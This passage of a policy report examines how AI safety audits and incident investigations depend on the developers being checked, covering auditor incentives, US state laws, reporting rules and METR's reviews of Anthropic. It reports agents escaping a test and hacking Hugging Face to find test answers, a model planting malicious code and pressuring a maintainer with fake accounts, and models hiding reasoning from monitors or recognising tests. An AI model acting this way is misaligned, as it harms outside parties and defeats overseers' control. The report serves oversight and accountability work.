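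The government may also leave the standards to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force putting the accord into practice and may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. American accountants regulated themselves in much the same way before the Enron scandal.

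On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that can assess AI models and systems. An Assembly committee, analysing an earlier version of the bill, described such an organisation as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

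The registry must be ready by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), this means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit under the White House accord, which is not a law, may fall outside that definition. By 2029, the accord's signatories will already have had auditors for two years, and Illinois's compulsory audits will have been running for one.

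OpenAI, which the auditors would examine, backed both Californian laws. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the sponsor of Senate Bill 813. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws and argued that California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

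California's frontier AI law does not itself require an outside audit, so the registry will limit which auditors frontier developers may hire without requiring them to hire one. Illinois does require them to hire an independent auditor, but lets them choose which one. The draft federal Great American AI Act also provides for verification organisations. A licensed auditor in any of these schemes can still have a strong reason to please the client, as Gujarat's certified auditors did.

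### Which remedies remove which rewards

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable firm, and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
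|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company's chance to shop for a mild auditor, and the auditor's gain from a name for leniency | Careless work, and consulting sold on the side |
| Pooled fees | The company's power to withhold or squeeze the fee | The company's choice of auditor, unless someone else makes it |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job or a consulting contract soon after the audit | The wish to keep the client next year |
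| Accreditation | Unqualified auditors | The company's choice among the qualified ones |
| An auditor of auditors | Confidence that nobody will notice a weak or false report | The reward for leniency, which now carries a risk |

Assigning auditors at random removes the most company influence over the audit and has met the most resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the financial regulator never adopted the plan. In AI, the practical difficulty is the small number of qualified auditors. If a state has five qualified firms and three are excluded because they recently worked for the developer, only two are left to draw from. A random assignment for three years, with no renewal, would give an auditor time to learn the developer's systems and remove its incentive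 to please the developer.

Pooled fees would cost companies little. Brundage and colleagues' very uncertain estimate is that a thorough audit costs $1 million, which would be 0.2% of the revenue of a company just large enough to need one in Illinois. The pool would need an honest manager, because an industry body that set the fees could underfund every auditor at once, while a single client can do this only to its own.

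The field is young, and most people who understand how frontier models are trained learned it at a frontier developer, so a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the best candidates. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would exclude fewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without all the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia.

Accreditation is the easiest remedy to legislate and the one companies object to least. It helps developers that want a good audit avoid incompetent auditors but, judging by the evidence from Gujarat, does little to stop developers that want a lenient one from getting it.

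Brundage and colleagues also propose an auditor of auditors for AI, a non-profit modelled on the American accounting board, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. This would raise *q*, the chance of discovery, while still letting companies choose their auditors, so it may be the easiest of the stronger remedies for them to accept. The non-profit would need to see the evidence the auditors saw. The accounting board can do this because audit firms keep their working papers for years. Illinois lets a developer restrict copying and note-taking, so much of the evidence behind an AI audit may never leave the developer's building, and an inspector would have to ask the developer for access to re-examine it.

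## Investigation after an incident

After harm or a near miss, investigators try to establish what happened and whether anyone broke a rule, whereas auditors look for weaknesses beforehand. Investigators have an advantage over auditors because an accident often leaves evidence that the company did not create and cannot edit, such as a victim's own records. But the developer holds most of the evidence that explains an AI incident, including the model's logs, its training history and records of staff decisions.

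### Six steps

An investigation depends on six steps, and under current American law the developer controls most of them.

1. Someone detects the event. If a model is in use only inside the company, this will usually be the company, unless a victim notices first.
2. The company decides whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident.
3. The company writes the report and sends it to the state.
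4. Someone preserves the evidence, nearly all of which sits on the company's computers.
5. Someone investigates. The company always can, while an outsider needs its consent or a legal power.
6. Someone decides what to publish. The company can publish its own account whenever it likes, and the state keeps the reports it receives confidential.

If an early step fails, the later steps usually do not happen. An event that nobody notices will not be investigated, and the state may never hear of one that the company judged not reportable.

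### What a company has to report

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
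- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Under the first three definitions, an incident is reportable only after harm has happened. If a foreign spy stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft would not be reportable under the first definition until it injured someone. Only the fourth definition covers near misses, and it requires the developer to judge what counts as deception and how much the risk has risen.

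New York adopted the same four definitions, and Illinois's are very similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The states differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single serious injury qualifies, as does unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, whether or not they injure anyone.

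| Rule | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| Illinois AISMA | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other incidents | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
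| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In those cases, developers report to an authority that can act on the warning, such as the police. For other incidents, Illinois requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, as Cooley explains.

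The report can be brief. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that later learns the incident was much worse than it reported may amend its report but does not have to. State officials must review what developers send them, but the reporting provisions set out no procedure for investigating. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

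### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had described as highly isolated. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the test's answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days.

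Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on July 19, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role on July 21. Hugging Face's announcement had therefore been public for four days before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

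OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what this meant. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's duties to its charitable mission, adds that on June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests.

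Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to California's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Both accounts could be partly right, because OpenAI's staff may not have grasped the significance of an alert on its network until they read Hugging Face's announcement. Outsiders can confirm the date of the announcement but must rely on OpenAI for the date of the alert.

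The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports, citing Politico, that the incident did not trigger California's disclosure rules. Three of the four definitions clearly did not apply, since nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth is more debatable. It may apply because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to provoke hacking, not an escape from OpenAI itself. But it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply went unnoticed, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot", which suggests that it did. The developer is the first to decide whether the definition applies, and it does so in private.

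A shorter deadline would not have changed this. New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, but they use essentially the same definitions, so an incident that is not reportable in California is not reportable there either. Neither law was in force in July, and Illinois's governor had signed its act only on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21. If the incident had qualified and the clock had started on July 20, the company would have had until July 23 to report it under New York's rule and until August 4 under California's.

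When the 72 hours begin could matter more in another case. Under New York's rule, they begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a court might treat engineers' knowledge as the company's. What OpenAI's team saw in May would probably not have met the definition of an incident. If it had, the deadline would have passed about six weeks before the break-in, when the people responsible for responding did not yet understand the problem.

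### Who kept the evidence and who examined it

When OpenAI rebuilt the affected internal system in early July, it wiped the messages that the agents had left for one another. The staff were repairing an outage and did not realise they were handling evidence. Enough evidence survived for OpenAI to publish a detailed timeline that begins on May 12. The incident section of California's law does not require a developer to preserve anything. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, however, the EU AI Act requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

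On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), lists 11 categories, including records about the unreleased model, earlier intrusions, and any concerns staff raised about safeguards. They warn of court sanctions if OpenAI fails to keep these records. They also demand that OpenAI stop this kind of test until it can show it can do so safely, and that it not punish whistleblowers. Several of the categories quote OpenAI's own blog post or news reports that rely on unnamed insiders. The officials could be specific only about what was already public, so they added broad requests for everything else.

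Three sets of investigators examined the break-in that summer. Hugging Face published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI investigated itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike checking its conclusions, and published a full technical report on August 26. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own report on why the models had misbehaved.

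Hugging Face did not need permission to examine its own servers, which makes its report the hardest for OpenAI to influence. But as the victim, it could see only its own side of the incident and could not have known about the signs in May or the decision to continue in June. METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's side because OpenAI agreed to work with them, but they had no legal power to demand documents it wanted to withhold.

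The Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw OpenAI's internal review, belongs to the board of the non-profit that controls the company. It was already responsible for overseeing safety in OpenAI's model development. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. If the committee had been told, it was overseeing an inquiry into its own decisions. Otherwise, investigators needed to find out why it had not been told.

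OpenAI nevertheless published far more than the law required, including the warning signs it had missed in May. A company that wanted only to protect itself could have left those out, and outsiders would have struggled to find them.

OpenAI's disclosures were still incomplete. On July 28, the company reported "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed login details on other services, and nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. In November, California's complaint alleged that OpenAI had recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may measure different things, since an agent can escape control without logging in to anyone's account. But the larger number emerged only after the state had begun to investigate.

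### Prosecutors and regulators

California Attorney General Rob Bonta said on October 1 that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). He sued the company on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

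These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the account they give. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would continue to work with the Attorney General's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major developer had identified.

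The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its frontier AI law. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. These older laws do not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, so the state could sue over an event that the newer law did not require OpenAI to report. But the state first had to learn about the event, and it did because Hugging Face and OpenAI made it public.

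The European Commission has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August. Some lawyers argue that these incidents fall under the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a product's release. If they are right, the EU's broader definition of an incident would not help, because the Act would not cover the activity in which the incidents occurred.

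### Anthropic's incidents and a British test

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to search their own records or to publish what they find, although it is unclear from the announcements alone which happened.

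In another incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Both organisations published accounts of the incident in October 2026, the institute in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

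The institute reported that no harm resulted. Its investigators also reran the scenario with changes, which air-accident investigators cannot do with a crash. When they told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately whether such an attack would be harmful, it often answered yes. These reruns are evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that the model attacked only because it believed nobody real was involved.

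Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The test had run with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, which affects how much of the blame lies with the people who set it up. Both accounts come from organisations that had a part in the event and something to protect. The institute was investigating a test it had designed and run, and Anthropic was judging a model it had trained and sells.

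Two accounts from parties with a stake in the findings are still better than one. The institute had no reason to excuse the model, Anthropic had no reason to excuse the test, and either could point out anything important the other left out. Their agreement that the model behaved badly is more convincing because Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny it. Neither had the same incentive to examine what both may have got wrong, such as whether anyone should run such tests with a live internet connection.

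The replays will also become less informative as models get better at recognising tests. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but more often remarked that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they were better behaved or because they were better at recognising a test, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which.

### How investigators handle air accidents

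In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, rather than the company involved, runs the investigation of every civil air accident. The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. An airline must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and records until the board's investigators take charge. Airliners also carry flight recorders, which are already collecting the most important evidence when an accident happens.

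The board has only a few hundred employees, and none of them knows a particular aircraft as well as the engineers who designed it. It therefore appoints the manufacturer, the airline and others as "parties" to the investigation. They supply specialists who help examine the evidence under the board's direction. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can propose conclusions, but only the board decides the probable cause. The law bars the use of its report in lawsuits for damages so that people can speak more freely.

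A case from 2024 shows how much this arrangement still depends on the manufacturer. On January 5 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon. The board's investigators soon established from the aircraft that four bolts were missing. To learn why, they needed to know who had removed the panel at Boeing's factory the previous September, but Boeing had no record of the work. Two months after the accident, the board's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not named the workers on the team concerned. Boeing provided the names soon afterwards. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident.

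In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists information, without permission, about the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation into a panel that blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The board cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering but kept the company as a party to the investigation because it still needed Boeing's engineers. A year later, the board found that Boeing had failed to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately.

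The board still relied on the manufacturer for information, but its independence let it decide what to ask, notice that an answer was missing, complain in public and write the final report. In the OpenAI case, by contrast, the company chose its advisers, the outside non-profits worked by agreement, and the state had to go to court.

### Is it too late by then?

An investigation cannot undo harm, such as the deaths in an epidemic that an AI system helped someone cause. Even for harm on a smaller scale, the lessons may come too late to prevent another incident. After the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators identified the cause in outline within weeks, but the aircraft kept flying, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first. The final report on the first crash appeared seven months after the second.

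Investigators also see only the incidents that someone detects. Suppose a developer's own monitoring finds 20 escapes by its agents in a year, outsiders find 10, and 4 of these appear on both lists. The developer therefore caught 4 of the outsiders' 10, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all escapes, the true total is:

20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

The two lists together contain 26 different escapes, so 24 of the estimated 50 went unnoticed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the lists are independent, which is doubtful here because everyone is more likely to notice a spectacular escape. That would make the true total higher than 50. A regulator also needs both lists to make the estimate, and California complains that OpenAI has not handed over its list.

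Defenders of post-incident investigation can reply that it deters bad decisions, because a developer that expects outsiders to reconstruct its decisions has a reason to make ones it can defend. But the threat can also backfire, since a company that faces lawsuits over the incidents it finds may prefer not to look very hard for them. American aviation deals with this problem by protecting pilots who come forward. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way.

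Investigations also produce findings that help prevent later accidents. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the hacking test, and that 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among these. Agents that could not succeed kept going and took greater risks, in some cases because they wrongly believed that the answers they already had would not pass. Other developers can respond by checking which of their tests contain impossible tasks and giving models an acceptable way to give up.

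An incident also provides evidence that no forecast can. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and in general terms it was, because researchers had warned for years that capable agents might escape from tests. But a company can answer a forecast by saying that its own test environment is secure. OpenAI could no longer say this after July, and it tightened its controls, delayed training and asked California for stricter rules. Legislators and judges also find it easier to act on an event than on a probability.

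The replies are strongest for dangers that first appear as smaller failures, and only if someone reports those failures. International aviation rules require countries to investigate serious near misses involving larger aircraft as well as crashes. The American frontier AI laws leave out most near misses. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first yearly summary of reviewed incidents on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If no developer or member of the public reported the Hugging Face break-in to the office, the summary will not include the best-known AI incident of the year.

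The monitoring rule that OpenAI requested from California in August would fill part of this gap. It would cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI's request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company. He argues that the cost would fall hardest on smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition, but thinks the protections may be necessary. The rule might not cover agents that break into only their own developer's systems. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems in July.

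## Why verification depends on the company being verified

OpenAI knows how many times its agents have escaped from tests. The public does not, and California's Attorney General complains that he lacks the details even after serving subpoenas. The argument that verification depends on the company starts from cases like this one:

1. Verifying a claim takes evidence.
2. The company makes or holds most of the evidence that matters.
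3. The company gains from a favourable finding.
4. The verifier often cannot tell that something is missing.
5. So a clean finding is only as reliable as the company's candour.

Candour here requires a company to tell the truth, look for evidence that reflects badly on it, and hand that evidence over without waiting for the right question.

The conclusion applies only to clean findings. Companies rarely forge evidence against themselves, so an auditor who finds a breach in a company's own logs can usually believe it. The conclusion is also a little too strong, because the premises are qualified with "most" and "often". A verifier that has its own evidence, or notices a gap, relies less on the company's candour, and how much less matters in practice.

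Even a company that wants to disclose everything can leave things out. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, for hacking tests in which Claude had reached real systems. It reported three incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts, an omission it noticed in August while assembling records for METR. Those transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Readers of the July announcement had no way to notice the gap.

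### Dependence and conflict of interest

A state inspector who earns a fixed salary and is barred from ever working in the AI industry has no conflict of interest, but she can still depend completely on the company she inspects. If she wants to know whether a developer monitors its internal models, she may have only the monitoring logs the developer sends her. If the developer leaves out the logs from one data center, her honest report will be wrong.

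If the developer hires an auditor who can log in to every server, read every message and question anyone in the building, the auditor hardly depends on the company for evidence and will probably find the unmonitored data center. But he has a conflict of interest because he hopes to keep the contract, so he may call a serious breach a minor gap.

Self-attestation has both problems, because the person who signs the declaration works for the company and outsiders see only what the company chose to write down.

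It is easy to apply the wrong remedy, because independent pay and better access solve different problems. The inspector would still be missing the logs if a different fund paid her, and the auditor would care just as much about next year's contract if he could log in to more systems. The Gujarat experiment worked by changing the auditors' incentives, but those auditors could already put their own probes in the chimneys.

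Critics of AI auditing often conflate conflicts of interest with dependence on the audited company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not do the job because its staff have close social ties to AI companies and share a research center with some of their employees, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The social ties are a possible conflict of interest, which METR discloses. The revocable authority makes METR dependent on Anthropic, and moving to another office would not change that. METR also notes on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which are credits for running their models.

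### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a regulator believes, before any audit, that 80% of companies comply with a rule. Compliant companies always pass the audit, and the audit catches a share *d* of the companies in breach. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a company with a clean report really complies is:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *d*))

For example, if 800 of 1,000 audited companies comply, those 800 pass. An audit that catches 90% of breaches fails 180 of the other 200 and passes 20. Of the 820 clean reports, 800, or about 98%, are correct.

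If the companies select the evidence and the audit therefore catches only 20% of breaches, 40 of the 200 companies in breach fail and 160 pass. Of the 960 clean reports, 800 are right, or about 83%. Without any audit, the regulator would have guessed that 80% of companies comply, so it learns very little from the audit.

The two audits could produce identical reports. A reader who assumes the better audit was used will expect one clean report in 41 to be wrong, but if the companies selected the evidence, one in six will be wrong.

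The catch rate also varies with the kind of breach. Suppose that half of the 200 companies in breach are careless and half are hiding something. The audit catches 90% of the careless ones but only 10% of the others, because they choose what the auditor sees. Catching 90 careless companies is useful, but 90 of the 100 companies in breach that receive clean reports are hiding something.

### What each kind of access can support

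The number of breaches an auditor can catch depends heavily on what the auditor may see and test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguished three kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only put questions to a system and look at its answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's inner workings, such as its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, including its code, data and internal test results. At the time, audits of the leading systems relied mainly on black-box access. Brundage and colleagues reported that most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025.

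An auditor can prove that a released product does something wrong by using it as any customer would. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a break-in, for example, the auditor doesn't need to see its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the company gives the auditor the same system as everyone else. An auditor with an anonymous paid account can be fairly confident of this, but one who uses a special connection set up by the company has to check that the system is the same.

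To learn what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, an auditor needs a version without them, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. With white-box access, the auditor can also retrain the model to draw out skills it does not show when asked, and look inside it for signs that it recognises a test. This gives much stronger support to a claim that the model *cannot* do something. But the auditor cannot learn from model weights who approved a release or whether a manager ignored a warning.

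Answering those questions requires the company's records and staff. Logs can show whether a safeguard was running on a given day, and a full set of test results can show whether the company published typical results or its best ones. Staff can explain what the records mean and mention things they omit, such as two earlier test runs with worse scores. Interviews are less useful if the company chooses who attends.

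The hardest claim to support is that a company has no undisclosed models. An auditor who wants to rule out a secret model can try compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work its records explain, but even good records may leave too much unexplained. In a hypothetical example, the chips can perform 10^28 operations a year and the records explain 95% of that. The unexplained 5% is 5 × 10^26 operations, enough to train five models at the 10^26 threshold in the American frontier laws. To rule out even one such model, the records would have to explain more than 99% of the computing.

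### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues base their four assurance levels on these differences. A reader can tell from each level what the auditor did and what they still had to assume.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal documents | The company's formal statements, largely at face value |
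| 2: moderate | Several months of repeating some of the company's tests, sampling its records and interviewing staff | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: high | Several years, with access to every model and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

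At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, an auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for one launch. An auditor could rule out undisclosed training by the company above an agreed size only at the third level.

Audits at the lower levels are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding fraud. A first-level audit cannot detect intentional concealment, and a second-level audit relies on the assumption that nobody is trying hard to conceal anything. A clean finding at either level is therefore subject to the fifth step of the argument, and means only that the company complies if it has been honest with the auditor.

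In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third level at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They very roughly estimated that either level would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit.

Verification is difficult mainly for reasons other than cost. One is that an auditor cannot easily establish whether the company has disclosed everything relevant. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, and an engineer can switch off a safety feature with a small change. Proving that nobody has done either is much harder than examining what the company presents. Compute accounting would help with large secret training runs, but it is technically difficult and would not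 reveal weights copied to a USB stick.

Secrecy also makes verification difficult because, as in arms control, the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything more, but they still require too much computation to be practical for frontier AI. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested sealed computing environments that protect both the model and the test questions, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

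### METR and Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what auditors can do today. Brundage and colleagues count the first review among the earliest level 1 audits. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR judges that argument rather than building its own case from scratch.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted report and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several of these concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence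 that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models.

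METR's questions led to a correction that might not otherwise have happened. But Anthropic did the investigating, and if it had repeated its first answer, METR could have done little to show it was wrong.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report based its case partly on a staff survey, stating that none of 16 participants thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found in another Anthropic document that five of the 16 had at first thought this likely or already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, though it did not know enough about the process to say how much.

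METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Part of its confidence therefore came from evidence that Anthropic did not control.

Anthropic could veto publication of that review. It kept the same right over a later one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic did not use its veto in either case, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers cannot see blocked reviews, so published reviews alone are weak evidence about how companies use a veto.

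The terms improved in October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. So an evaluator with deep access and the social ties that worry Gyges still published a disagreement.

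Better access made METR less dependent on Anthropic's account, but the public has to rely on METR's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on them, which is a real safeguard. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might interpret it differently, but nobody outside can do so without seeing it.

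Other developers have made similar arrangements. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise gave METR more direct access and editorial independence than earlier projects had. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee. None of these companies was legally required to give outsiders access.

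### Could penalties replace evidence?

A regulator could try to do without most verification by heavily penalizing false declarations. A company that faces ruin for a false declaration has a strong reason to make a true one. European rules for toys and other ordinary products rely partly on this incentive, because a manufacturer that declares its own product safe accepts legal responsibility for it.

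Penalizing a false declaration still requires someone to prove later that it was false. Under the condition for compliance given earlier, *g* < *p* × *F*, a breach worth $100 million requires a penalty above $1 billion if the chance of detection is one in ten. If the chance is one in a thousand, the penalty must exceed $100 billion, which no legislature has proposed and which could bankrupt a small company many times over. Penalties work for claims that will be tested over time, such as a promise that a released model resists a common attack, but they are much less effective for claims about what happened inside the company.

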